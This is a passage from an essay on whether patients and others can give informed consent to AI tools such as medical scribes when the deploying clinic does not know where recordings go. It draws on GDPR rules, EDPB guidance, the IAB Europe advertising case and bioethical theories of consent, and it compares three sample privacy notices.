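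Vendors also use contractual consent as a defence against their own users. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The vendor of an AI scribe would find this argument harder to use against a patient, who never accepted its terms. It would have to rely on whatever the patient agreed to in the consulting room.

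## What data protection law requires the deployer to know

In the European Union, the patient's permission may also have to meet the General Data Protection Regulation's (GDPR) standard for consent, whatever the clinic and its vendor have agreed. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. If a receptionist says "we record unless you object", a patient who stays silent has not given unambiguous consent. An employee whose manager wants an AI note-taker in her appraisal may not feel free to refuse.

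Specific consent covers only the purposes the person was told about. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives the example of a cable television company that collects viewing habits to recommend films and needs new consent before it lets advertisers use them. A scribe vendor that starts training a model on recordings made for note-taking is in much the same position.

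For consent to be informed, the Board expects the person to know at least six things:

- who the controller is (here the clinic, which decides why and how the data is used)
- the purpose of each use
- what type of data is involved
- that she can withdraw
- whether the data will feed certain automated decisions
- the risks of sending it to a country without adequate protection

If another company will rely on the same consent as a controller, the clinic must name that company too. The clinic does not have to name processors, the companies that handle the recording on its behalf.

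The clinic must separately give patients a privacy notice that lists the recipients of their data "or categories of recipients", and processors count as recipients. Under guidance that the Board has endorsed, a controller should normally name the recipients. If it gives categories instead, it should be as specific as possible about what the recipients do, their sector and their location. For example, "a speech-to-text company in Ireland" might be specific enough, but "trusted technology partners" would not. The notice must also state how long the data will be kept, or how the clinic decides this.

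A clinic that cannot name its transcription company can therefore still obtain valid consent under the Board's guidelines. This makes some sense, because the company, as a processor, may act only on the clinic's instructions, so its identity usually makes little difference to what the patient is agreeing to. However, the clinic does need to know how the recordings will be used. If the company trains its own models on them, "to help the doctor take notes" doesn't fully state the purpose. The company is also a controller for that training, so the patient should have been told its name. The clinic also needs to know which countries the recordings reach, so that it can tell whether it must warn the patient about transfers abroad.

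### Getting the names by asking

A patient can ask for the names of those who have received their data. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (case C-154/21), decided in January 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had asked the Austrian postal service who had received his data. The company first told him that it offered data to business customers for marketing. During the proceedings it added some types of customer, including mail-order retailers, IT companies, charities and political parties. The court held that he was entitled to know the recipients' identities. A controller may give categories of recipient instead only if it is impossible to identify the recipients, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

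The ruling lets a European patient find out which company transcribed her visit, which an American patient could not do under HIPAA. But the clinic normally has a month to reply, and by then the doctor has already made the recording. The answer can help her decide whether to allow the next recording.

The table compares what the clinic must tell her at each stage.

| The patient's question | Before valid consent | In the privacy notice | If she asks for her data |
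|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | Other controllers relying on her consent | Recipients or categories, including processors | Actual recipients, with narrow exceptions |
| For what use? | Each purpose | Each purpose and its legal basis | Each purpose |
| For how long? | Not on the Board's minimum list | The period, or how the clinic sets it | The period, or how the clinic sets it |
| Does it train models? | Yes, if training is a purpose | Yes, if training is a purpose | Yes, if training is a purpose |
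| What happens when terms change? | She can withdraw, and a new purpose may need new consent | The clinic must tell her before a new purpose begins | She learns the position at the time |
| Who answers for harm? | The controller's identity | How to reach the controller and complain to an authority | How to complain to an authority |

### A list of every company

The clinic can answer a request for names only if it has them. In July 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how far down the chain a controller has to look. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) says the controller should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor "readily available at all times", whatever the risk. Identity here means a name, an address, a contact person and a description of what the company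 does with the data.

The Board acknowledged that the provisions on processors do not explicitly require this. It inferred the requirement from a controller's other duties, such as answering access requests, reacting quickly to security breaches and telling recipients when it erases a patient's data. A list also helps if a company in the middle of the chain goes bankrupt and the clinic needs to reach the next one.

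The higher the risk, the more thoroughly the clinic has to check these companies. It must satisfy itself that each one offers sufficient guarantees, but it can start from the vendor's information and follow up on anything that looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to demand a copy of every subprocessor's contract. A school that uses an AI service to plan its staff rota and a clinic that records psychotherapy both need the full list of companies, but the clinic would be expected to examine the evidence for each company's guarantees much more closely.

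The vendor should supply the list of subprocessors without being asked and keep it current. A clinic that has never opened its vendor's subprocessor page therefore falls short of the Board's standard, as does a vendor that treats the names as confidential. Opinions of this kind do not bind clinics directly, but the national authorities that investigate clinics use them as guidance.

Writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Bird & Bird data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman argues that giving patients and customers this much detail would be difficult for any controller and probably unachievable for small and medium-sized ones. Such businesses often rely on online software, which tends to have long chains of subprocessors. She also doubts that the information would be useful to the people who received it.

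The Board's approach partly answers this, because the clinic doesn't have to compile the list itself. A vendor can draw up one list for all its customers, and a two-doctor practice only has to keep a copy. The clinic can't delegate the checking as easily. Health data calls for closer scrutiny, and a small practice may have nobody who can understand a security audit. It can look for a vendor with a recognised certification, which the Board accepts as evidence, but it has little power over a vendor whose own suppliers won't cooperate. As Boardman points out, controllers can meet these duties only if processors give them the necessary information and tools.

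Her objection is a good reason to place more of the burden on vendors, but a weaker one to excuse the clinic. If the clinic cannot find out where a recording goes, it can choose another product or take notes by hand.

### The advertising auction

A complete list may also be too long for anyone to use, as Boardman's doubt about usefulness suggests. European regulators faced this problem in a case about online advertising, which is probably the closest precedent for asking people to consent to data flows they cannot follow.

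Websites often sell advertising space by automatic auction while a page loads, a process called real-time bidding. A company acting for the website offers the space through an exchange, which sends information about the visitor to companies acting for advertisers. These companies bid, and the winner's advertisement appears. The information can include the visitor's location, age, search history and recent purchases. Thousands of companies take part, and a company can receive the data even if it doesn't win.

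IAB Europe, an association of advertising companies, created the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) to help them obtain permission. The framework sets rules for the pop-up that asks a visitor to accept or refuse various uses of her data. The pop-up software records her choices in a code called a TC String and makes it available to participating companies. The software produced a string even for visitors who refused everything.

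After complaints from several countries, the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022* (2022) held that consent collected in this way was invalid. Visitors could learn little about what companies would do from some of the stated purposes, such as "Measure content performance". The pop-up gave no overview of the types of data collected, and companies could combine the data with information they already held about visitors, who had no way of knowing what that information was.

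The authority also objected to the number of recipients. Visitors were asked to approve hundreds of companies at once and would have needed a disproportionate amount of time to read about them. At two minutes per company, reading about 500 companies would take almost 17 hours. The authority concluded in paragraph 472 that the large number of possible recipients was "not compatible with the condition of a sufficiently informed consent", or with the wider duty of transparency.

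The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for complying with the law. In *Impossible Asks*, Veale, Nouwens and Santos (2022) argued that IAB Europe could not fix the problem by adapting its framework unless real-time bidding changed fundamentally.

### What remains of paragraph 472

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 that court found procedural faults in the decision and referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered in March 2024 that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the visitor's IP address. It also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller of the strings even without direct access to the data, but was not automatically responsible for what other companies did with visitors' data afterwards.

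On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, then decided the case itself and reached largely the same result. It confirmed the fine and held that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for the strings, but rejected the authority's finding that IAB Europe was also jointly responsible for processing entirely within the auction.

Both sides presented the judgment as a success. IAB Europe (2025) stressed that the court had annulled the decision and confirmed IAB Europe's limited role. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, insisted in *facts about the brussels court of appeal judgement of 14 may 2025* that the court had annulled only three points in the decision. According to Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025), the court annulled the original decision but replaced it with its own, which endorsed most of the findings.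 This explains both positions, and the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) gives a similar account.

IAB Europe had challenged the authority's finding, in paragraph 472, that so many recipients made informed consent impossible. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) dismissed the whole ground of appeal containing this challenge, but for different reasons. IAB Europe had not told visitors who received their strings, why it processed them or how long it kept them, and it had never asked for consent to create them. The court did not discuss how many recipients would be too many, and did not need to, since the authority had argued that the breach rested on several findings and would stand even if one was wrong.

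Paragraph 472 also concerns the data that companies send out in the auction, and the court held that IAB Europe was not responsible for processing at that stage. The paragraph therefore remains a regulator's view, which the other European authorities concerned had endorsed and the court did not overturn. A lawyer could cite the paragraph as persuasive, but could not cite the 2025 judgment as authority that a large number of recipients is enough to invalidate consent. DLA Piper adds that the judgment covers only earlier versions of the framework, and that the current version already addresses many of the criticisms.

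### How closely an AI vendor resembles the auction

The most important difference is that companies in the auction used visitors' data for their own purposes, while a scribe vendor's subprocessors are supposed to handle the recording only on the clinic's instructions, which reach them through a series of contracts. There are also far fewer subprocessors than companies in the auction. A patient who spent two minutes on each of ten subprocessors would finish in twenty minutes. Few patients would do this, but they could, and a clinic could explain the subprocessors that matter in much less time.

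An AI vendor is more like the auction if it reserves the right to use recordings for its own purposes, or shares them with partners that reserve the same right. An agent that chooses its own tools is also somewhat like the auction, because who receives the data depends on what happens at that moment. Paragraph 472 would be a reasonable argument against a consent form that covered hundreds of possible tools, each free to reuse the data, but a poor one against a vendor with a dozen subprocessors under strict contracts.

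In the same case, IAB Europe argued that it was not a controller because it had no access to the data, and the courts rejected this. Similarly, a clinic cannot escape responsibility by saying that it cannot see what happens inside its vendor's systems. The Market Court also held that IAB Europe could not rely on websites to give visitors the information it owed them. By the same reasoning, a scribe vendor that trains models for its own purposes must inform patients itself rather than leave all the explaining to the clinic.

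The court did not accept that informing visitors was impossible or would have taken disproportionate effort, because IAB Europe had influence over how the framework operated. A small clinic has much less influence over its vendor, but it could not use the exception for impossibility or disproportionate effort for consultations it records. That exception applies only when an organisation gets someone's data from a source other than that person.

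The judges also criticised the framework's security. IAB Europe checked the pop-up software once, in advance, but nobody checked individual strings, so a company could have forged a visitor's consent. A chart entry that software fills in automatically has the same weakness.

### When consent is not the legal basis

European organisations often use personal data without asking for consent, which is one of six legal bases under the GDPR. The others include performing a contract, complying with a legal duty, carrying out a public task and pursuing a legitimate interest. ELIXIR Luxembourg's *Considered Background Documents* quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board that no basis ranks above the others and that an organisation must identify its basis at the outset. Using health data requires an additional ground, such as the patient's explicit consent or the provision of health care.

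A public hospital can often process data from a consultation as part of treating the patient, without relying on consent, and a state school may be able to rely on its public task. An employer usually needs a legal basis other than consent because employees are rarely free to refuse. Even when the hospital doesn't rely on consent, the doctor may still have to ask the patient's permission because of a confidentiality rule or a law against secret recording. But if the hospital would process the data anyway on another basis, she would mislead the patient by telling him that the processing depends on his consent.

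Choosing another basis doesn't remove the need to know where the data goes. The duty to inform people still applies, and so does the Board's advice to keep a full list of processors. To rely on a legitimate interest, an organisation must also pass three tests:

1. It must have a genuine and lawful interest in using the data.
2. It must need the data to pursue that interest.
3. The person's own interests must not outweigh it.

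For the third test, the organisation has to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people can see it and what the people it concerns would reasonably expect. Suppose a law firm wants to use an AI service to search old case files that mention former opponents and witnesses. If the firm doesn't know whether the vendor's staff can read the files or whether other companies receive them, it can't properly weigh the effect on those opponents and witnesses.

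The Market Court also ruled against IAB Europe on this point, finding that none of the possible legal bases for processing the strings applied. IAB Europe had the burden of proving legitimate interest, and the court found that it had not sufficiently explained what it had weighed or shown that it had considered what visitors would reasonably expect.

### Withdrawing after the model is trained

When an organisation relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Suppose a clinic's patient agrees in March that a vendor may train a model on her recordings, the vendor trains it in April, and she withdraws in May. The vendor must then stop using her recordings for training, and it normally has to delete them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. The clinic also needs its list of recipients if it erases data at her request, because it must tell each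 company that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Her withdrawal does not make the April training unlawful if her consent was valid at the time. It is less clear whether the vendor has to do anything about the model. Her words may still influence its parameters, but the model doesn't necessarily contain personal data about her. In December 2024 the Board took the view that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that they can order a developer to delete a model that was trained unlawfully. That power may matter more to a patient whose consent was never valid, perhaps because nobody told her about the training, than to one who was told and later changed her mind.

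In the advertising case, the framework did not notify companies when a visitor withdrew her consent, so each found out only when it next read her consent string. The Belgian authority concluded that withdrawal was never immediate and could not be considered effective. A vendor that added recordings to a training set every night but processed withdrawals once a quarter would be open to the same criticism.

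A clinic can warn patients about most of this before they agree: "You can change your mind later, but the company may not be able to remove what its model has already learned from your recording."

### Proposed amendments and current checks

The EU may soon relax some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a first compromise among the member states that dropped several of the changes EDRi considered most dangerous, but still called for the whole package to be rejected. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its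 position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate with the Commission. The present rules apply until they agree.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council wants to let organisations develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent, as long as they weigh that interest against those of the people concerned and let them object. Many AI companies already rely on this basis for training, but the legality of doing so is disputed. If a vendor trained on an employer's ordinary staff records, the amendment would make it much harder to challenge the training solely because the staff had not consented. Staff could still object, but only if they knew that the vendor had their data, so the employer's list of recipients would become more important to them.

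A scribe vendor would probably gain less from this amendment. The Council's exception for sensitive data covers only traces that end up in training data incidentally, which hardly describes the health information in a recorded consultation. A company that finds incidental traces must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

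The Council's proposal on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, could help the vendor more. Such data would not count as personal data when held by a third party that could not identify the people it describes. If the vendor was allowed to pass coded transcripts to a model developer that could not identify the patients, the patients might have no GDPR rights against the developer. Companies that process data on the clinic's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR. The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. Depending on the final wording, this could make it harder for patients to obtain recipients' names.

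Regulators are checking how well organisations follow the existing rules on informing people. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced on 19 March that 25 authorities would examine controllers in different sectors during the year. They planned to compare findings in the second half of 2026, with a joint report to follow. The exercise covers organisations that may well use AI, though it is not specifically about AI. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg is concentrating on recruitment agencies. An agency that sends applicants' CVs to an AI service has to include the vendor in its privacy notice, at least as a category of recipient.

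## Whether a person can consent to risks the deployer cannot describe

Under European data protection law, an organisation should know every company that handles its data. The other rules are less strict, and they differ on whether consent is still valid when the organisation asking for it doesn't know which companies those are.

| Body of rules | What the intermediary has to find out | Whether permission can count if it doesn't know |
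|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US and UK courts) | What doctors generally know about the risk, and arguably more where finding out takes no medical skill | Usually, because courts rarely blame a doctor for silence about a risk she had no reason to know |
| Legal profession (American Bar Association advice) | The tool's terms and privacy policy, directly or through someone who has read them | For a tool that learns from client data, only if the lawyer explains the risk as well as she can |
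| Contract law (US) | Nothing, but terms it hasn't read still bind it | Yes, apart from grossly unfair or unexpected terms |
| Data protection law (EU) | The name and role of every company that handles the data | Yes without the processors' names, but not without the purposes |

These rules mostly settle who is at fault and who is bound. A doctor can be free of legal blame even though her patient agreed to something he would have refused if he had known more. The rules don't settle whether the patient's "yes" gives anyone moral permission to handle the recording.

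### The argument that she cannot consent

The case against the clinic's consent process has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patient gives informed consent only if somebody has disclosed the facts that are material to her decision.
2. Who receives the recording, for what use and for how long are material facts.
3. A clinic that cannot see the data flows cannot disclose these facts, and nobody else will tell her.
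4. Therefore, the patient does not give informed consent to the recording.

The third premise needs the words "nobody else" because a vendor could explain its data handling to patients itself, on a card in the waiting room for example. The clinic's ignorance would then matter much less. In practice, vendors largely leave the explaining to the clinic.

Many researchers accept something like the first premise. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe participation in AI as a ladder, on which people must be informed before they can consent and must consent before they can shape the outcome. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about people who influence AI systems without dealing with them directly. One type they describe, the well-intentioned practitioner, tries to arrange meaningful participation for others. A doctor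 who uses an AI scribe has a similar job. She at least meets the patient, but usually knows far less about the system than an AI developer does.

### What the patient has to know

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the best-known defence of this premise, their account of autonomous authorisation, in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. On their account, a person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out, which she can't do if she has badly misunderstood the act. She and the person asking must also share an understanding of what she is authorising. If a doctor and his patient both wrongly believe that the scribe types up what it hears and keeps no other record of it, they share an understanding, but it is not an accurate understanding of the tool they are using.

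Faden and Beauchamp value disclosure as a means to understanding. If the patient had already read the vendor's website, the doctor might not need to tell her anything. The premise therefore needs a small correction, because their account requires her to understand the material facts, wherever she learned them.

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, think this account mistakes the purpose of disclosure. They imagine a trial of a drug with four risks, A to D. In one version, the researcher knows about A and B, and nobody has discovered C or D. She tells a volunteer about A and B and warns him there may be unknown risks. In another version, she also knows about C but tells the volunteer the same thing. Both volunteers understand the same facts, yet only the first seems to have given valid consent.

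Both volunteers have the same understanding, so that can't explain the difference. Bromwich and Millum argue that it arises because the second researcher controlled the volunteer's decision by choosing what the volunteer could consider. They call this "fraudulent disclosure", although the researcher may have meant well, perhaps wanting to spare the volunteer worry.

*Informed Consent* (2021), by the same two philosophers, sets separate requirements for disclosure and understanding. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person agreeing needs to understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. She doesn't have to understand the risks, as long as she had a fair opportunity to.

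Bromwich and Millum point to a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 64% of whom did not identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent required people to understand every material fact, researchers would have enrolled most of these patients without valid consent. Bromwich and Millum think many of the patients may have consented validly, though perhaps not wisely.

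On this view the first premise is false, because the clinic has to disclose only the material facts it knows. A clinic that doesn't know which company transcribes its visits isn't withholding the name from patients. The view seems too generous, since a clinic could reduce its duties by learning less. Bromwich and Millum partly answer this worry with a separate professional duty to know. A researcher who misses a widely reported risk wrongs the volunteer, even if the volunteer's consent is still valid. If she deliberately avoids learning something she has reason to think would matter to him, she controls his decision, and his consent is in doubt. So a practice manager who leaves the vendor's email about subprocessors unopened to avoid explaining it to patients is in much the same position as one who reads it and says nothing.

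The vendor's knowledge is harder to deal with, because the doctor asks for consent but the vendor handles the recording and knows where it goes. If only the doctor's knowledge counts, the vendor can obtain valid permission by telling the doctor nothing. It makes more sense to count the vendor's knowledge as well, because the vendor also relies on the patient's agreement. Without that agreement, it would be listening to a private conversation. The vendor might then lack permission even if the doctor asked honestly. This extends Bromwich and Millum's view, which they developed for a researcher and a volunteer dealing with each other directly.

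### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a way of waiving particular claims against other people. For one operation, a surgical patient waives her claim that the surgeon not cut her, and she keeps her other claims. She can do this without a full account of the consequences. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an AI scribe waives part of her claim to a private conversation, so that the tool can pick up enough to write the note.

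This makes consent easier to give, but it also limits what the consent permits. If the vendor trains a model on the recording, it can't rely on her waiver, which didn't cover training. The clinic's ignorance doesn't invalidate her consent to note-taking, but uses nobody mentioned remain forbidden. She may have trouble enforcing this limit if neither she nor the clinic finds out about those uses.

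What the patient's waiver covers depends on how the doctor describes the tool. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people consent to specific propositions, and their consent doesn't transfer even to closely related ones. A patient might agree to "an AI tool will help with my notes" but refuse "a company in Virginia will keep a recording of my voice for 30 days", even if both sentences describe the same event.

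Taken strictly, this would mean that patients consent to very little, because every description omits something. Millum and Bromwich use the ordinary norms of conversation to work out what an incomplete description covers. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" permits her to put a thin needle in his arm and remove a small quantity. If she took two pints, she couldn't defend herself by saying that he had agreed to have blood drawn. By the same test, agreeing to "help with my notes" probably doesn't cover a year's storage.

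One drawback of relying on expectations is that companies can change them. If every scribe vendor trained on recordings and every patient knew it, a doctor's request for consent might come to cover training without anyone saying so.

### Which facts are material

The second premise is true of some data flows and false of others. Bromwich and Millum borrow Joel Feinberg's idea of an "inducement set", which contains every true proposition that would count for or against the decision if the person believed it. Since a researcher can't know exactly what this set contains, she should disclose what people usually find relevant, plus anything she has reason to think matters to this volunteer.

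The name of the cloud host would not matter to most patients, but it would to one who mentions that her former husband works there. Training on recordings and long storage matter to many more people, so the clinic should mention them even to patients who give no sign of concern. A clinic that can't name the cloud host has therefore usually not left out anything important, but not knowing whether the vendor trains on recordings is a serious gap.

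The clinic also knows that every such gap exists, and that fact is material. A patient would probably want to know that the doctor asking to record her has no idea who will receive the recording. She would also expect the doctor to tell her, because people who ask for permission usually know what they are asking for. By Millum and Bromwich's own three conditions, then, a doctor who knows she lacks this information and doesn't say so withholds something she ought to disclose.

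This weakens the third premise. The clinic can't disclose facts it doesn't know, but it can disclose that it doesn't know them.

### When admitting ignorance is enough

Admitting ignorance best supports valid consent when nobody has the answer. The volunteer's consent was valid partly because the researcher, who knew only about risks A and B, warned him that there might be others. A clinic can likewise tell patients that nobody knows whether someone will be able to identify them from anonymised transcripts in ten years.

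Some of these unknown risks concern what a company might infer from the data rather than what it collects. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of the retailer Target, whose algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A customer who knew exactly which purchases Target had recorded could still have been surprised by what it inferred. A clinic can warn of such inferences only in general terms, but it can also tell patients what limits are in place, such as a deletion date. That date doesn't tell a patient how likely a leak is, but a recording can no longer leak once every company has deleted it.

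An admission helps less if the vendor has the answer and won't give it. Bromwich and Millum accept that some information may stay private even though it matters to the decision. A volunteer who refuses to support adulterers might ask whether the researchers have been faithful to their partners. The researchers need not answer, but they must tell him they are withholding the information so that he can decide whether to go ahead without it. Similarly, a vendor might have a good security reason for keeping part of an audit report confidential.

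Bromwich and Millum describe a researcher who signs a lucrative contract not to disclose a drug's risks and then tells volunteers about the contract. They conclude that she was wrong to sign because she already had a duty to disclose those risks. A clinic that accepted a discount for keeping quiet about who can read its transcripts would have made the same mistake. Telling patients about the agreement would be better than hiding it, but it wouldn't justify having signed. A clinic that asked several vendors and got the same refusal from all of them has a better excuse, though it could still take notes without the tool.

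Admitting ignorance can even make the clinic's position worse when it could easily find the answer. "We don't know which company transcribes your visit" may be a fair statement when someone first notices that the information is missing. If it is still on the form a month later, the clinic has recognised that the fact matters and chosen not to find out, which is close to the wilful ignorance that Bromwich and Millum count as a form of control.

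### Broad consent and the blank cheque

A person who can accept one unknown risk might also be able to accept a range of future uses. *The biobank consent debate* (Manson, 2018) defends broad consent on roughly these grounds. Manson considers donors' decisions informed if the biobank truthfully tells them what kinds of research it allows and what kinds of people will have access.

*The ethics of biobanking* argues that all informed consent is to types of action, because nobody could specify every detail. Volunteers in an ordinary study usually consent to research by an institution, and nobody asks them again when one researcher replaces another. The patient's agreement to "a transcription company working for the clinic" could likewise remain valid if the clinic changed companies.

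Manson compares a biobank to someone who asks to borrow your camera for a long holiday and warns you that he will be out of reach. You might prefer him to call you before using it in the rain, but he can't promise that. He doesn't wrong you by asking on those terms, since you can refuse, but he would if he agreed to call first and then didn't. Manson concludes that a truthful request without coercion wrongs nobody, even if the other person would have preferred different terms.

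Ploug and Holm replied in 2019 that his analogy misrepresents how biobank research works. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), they also argue that broad consent can expire, because the methods, purposes, types of data and governance can all change after someone consents. In Europe, broad consent to the use of medical data can last up to 30 years, according to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, and laws and research practices can change radically in that time. For an AI scribe, consent may expire much sooner, as Anthropic's changes to its retention terms in 2026 showed.

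Ploug and Holm propose "meta consent", in which people choose in advance how and when they want to be asked for consent. A patient might accept any change of cloud host but want a new request before a company trains on her recordings. Manson objects that this would be expensive, because a biobank would have to track everyone's choices and some people would never reply. He compares meta consent to settling a debate about tax by letting everyone choose their own rate. If a small clinic's AI scribe had only one privacy setting for all patients, the clinic also couldn't carry out the choices it had offered.

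Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, give a different reason for preferring broad consent. Once a biobank has a sample, the physical risk to the donor is minimal. The main risks are that someone leaks or steals her information, or researchers use the sample in a way that violates her values. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that these risks depend more on how the biobank is run than on any particular study. A donor who knows who stores the data and who decides on access may therefore have the information she needs most. They still want the consent to be "deep", with strong ethical review and continuing communication with donors.

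*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* calls this "consent to governance". The donor gives up control over individual studies and trusts a group to make those decisions. The arrangement could suit AI scribes, because a patient cares less about which server processed her words than about the rules its operator must follow.

A biobank can describe its own governance, but the clinic would have to describe the governance of several other companies. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept knowledge of the organisation that holds the data as a substitute for knowledge of each study. A patient has neither kind of knowledge if her clinic can't identify the organisations that hold her recording, or the rules they follow.

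In *A blank check or a global public good?*, several members of research ethics committees in Colombia compared broad consent to a blank cheque or a back door, and committee members stressed the need to limit future uses. Manson agrees that broad consent, which covers a restricted set of uses and users, differs from blanket consent, which covers any use. Manson and the committee members therefore disagree less than the blank cheque comparison suggests. A patient can consent without knowing exactly who will use the data if the form limits what can be done with it. A form that allows "any purpose permitted by our suppliers' terms" sets no fixed limit, because the suppliers can broaden those terms later.

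### Doubts about consent itself

Some critics think better explanations would not solve the problem. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in "Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent" (2014) that organisations collect large datasets partly to discover uses nobody has thought of, so they can't list those uses in advance. An explanation simple enough to understand also leaves out details that matter, and adding them makes it too complicated.

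They also point out that people who share their data reveal things about those who don't. If thousands of patients let a vendor train on their visits, it might build a model that detects signs of depression in speech. Someone could then use the model on a patient who had always refused to let the scribe record her. Her refusal couldn't stop other patients from supplying the data that made the inference possible.

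Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent but have background rights and duties determine more of what organisations may do with data, so that less depends on consent. This fits well with the waiver account, under which the claims a patient has not waived protect her only if other people respect them.

Daniel Solove takes a similar middle position in "Murky Consent" (2024). He argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction, but that the law should treat it as murky and still let it grant a weak, restricted licence to use data, with duties attached. For the clinic's patient, such a licence could cover drafting her note but not the vendor's next product.

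Elettra Bietti is more critical in "Consent as a Free Pass" (2020), which concerns digital platforms. She argues that users' consent can't justify what platforms do when the platforms have so much power over the conditions in which people choose. Asking whether users were informed can also distract from whether the practice is fair. Some AI contracts use consent as a free pass. A vendor that makes the clinic promise it has obtained all necessary consents can cite that promise later, whatever the patients understood.

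Her objection is most persuasive when a use benefits only the company. It is weaker for note-taking, because patients may get a more accurate record and a doctor who looks at them instead of the screen. A clinic that stopped asking because consent is always imperfect would also remove a worried patient's one chance to refuse. Solove's weak licence seems to better describe what an imperfect "yes" can achieve.

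### Three versions of one notice

Suppose a clinic has read its contract and questioned its vendor. The vendor and two companies it hires handle the recording, and the contract forbids all three from training AI on it. They delete the audio and text after 30 days, but the model provider may keep text longer if a safety filter flags it. The vendor won't say who can read flagged text. The clinic considers three notices.

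The first is a false assurance: "Your recording is completely private and never leaves the clinic."

The second is a vague clause: "We may share your information with trusted partners to provide and improve our services."

The third is a frank statement:

"We use an AI tool to record visits and draft notes. Our supplier and two companies it hires handle the recording. Their names are on the back of this page. They are not allowed to use it to train AI. They delete the audio and text after 30 days, but one of them may keep text longer if its safety filter flags it. We asked who can read flagged text, and our supplier would not say. Nobody can rule out a leak. If there is one, we will tell you and help you complain, but we do not know which company would have to compensate you. We will ask you again before recording you under terms that are worse for your privacy. You can say no, and your doctor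 will take notes without the tool."

| The patient's question | False assurance | Vague clause | Frank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the recording? | Wrong answer | "Partners", unnamed | Three named companies |
| For what use? | No answer | Providing and improving services | Drafting notes, plus safety checks |
| For how long? | No answer | No answer | 30 days, or longer for flagged text |
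| Does it train models? | Implies that it doesn't | Unclear, since "improve" could include training | No, under the contract |
| What happens when terms change? | No answer | No answer | The clinic asks again if they get worse |
| Who answers for harm? | No answer | No answer | The clinic helps her complain, but doesn't know who pays |

The false assurance can't make the patient's consent informed, even if the receptionist who wrote it believed it. Bromwich and Millum don't count an honest mistake as fraudulent disclosure. But the patient agreed to a recording that stays in the clinic, and this one leaves it, so she doesn't understand what she is permitting. If the clinic knew the truth, it also controlled her decision by misleading her.

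A lawyer might like the vague clause because nothing in it is false, but the patient can't tell from it whether a company will train on her visit. The contract in this example forbids such training, so she might refuse because of something that won't happen. If she agrees, her waiver probably covers little more than the note, because few patients would take "improve our services" to mean anything specific.

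The frank statement takes about a minute to read aloud. A patient who hears it knows the companies, the purpose and the normal retention period. She also knows that a stranger might read her words if a filter flags them. If she plans to talk about an overdose, she may decide to refuse for that reason. If she agrees anyway, her consent seems informed, provided the clinic had a good reason to use a vendor that wouldn't answer its questions.

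The frank statement still has faults. The clinic does not know who would have to pay for a leak, but it could find out by asking a lawyer. It can also keep a promise to ask again only if the vendor tells it about changes in time. If nobody has arranged for the vendor to do so, that promise is a false assurance.

A clinic that wants every patient to use the scribe may still prefer the vague clause, because fewer patients in the New York survey agreed after reading a longer description. Some patients may have needed those details to realize that they objected, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't mean the longer notice failed.

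### A visit without the tool

The patient's freedom to refuse matters as much as the other facts in the notice. Manson's defence of broad consent depends on this freedom. A biobank needs enough donors, but rarely any particular one, and a person who dislikes its terms can stay out. But a patient has usually come to the clinic because she needs treatment. Bromwich and Millum give the example of a physician who won't treat a patient unless the patient joins a study, which undermines the voluntariness of the patient's consent. A clinic that refused to see patients unless they accepted the scribe would put them under similar pressure, especially if no other clinic were nearby.

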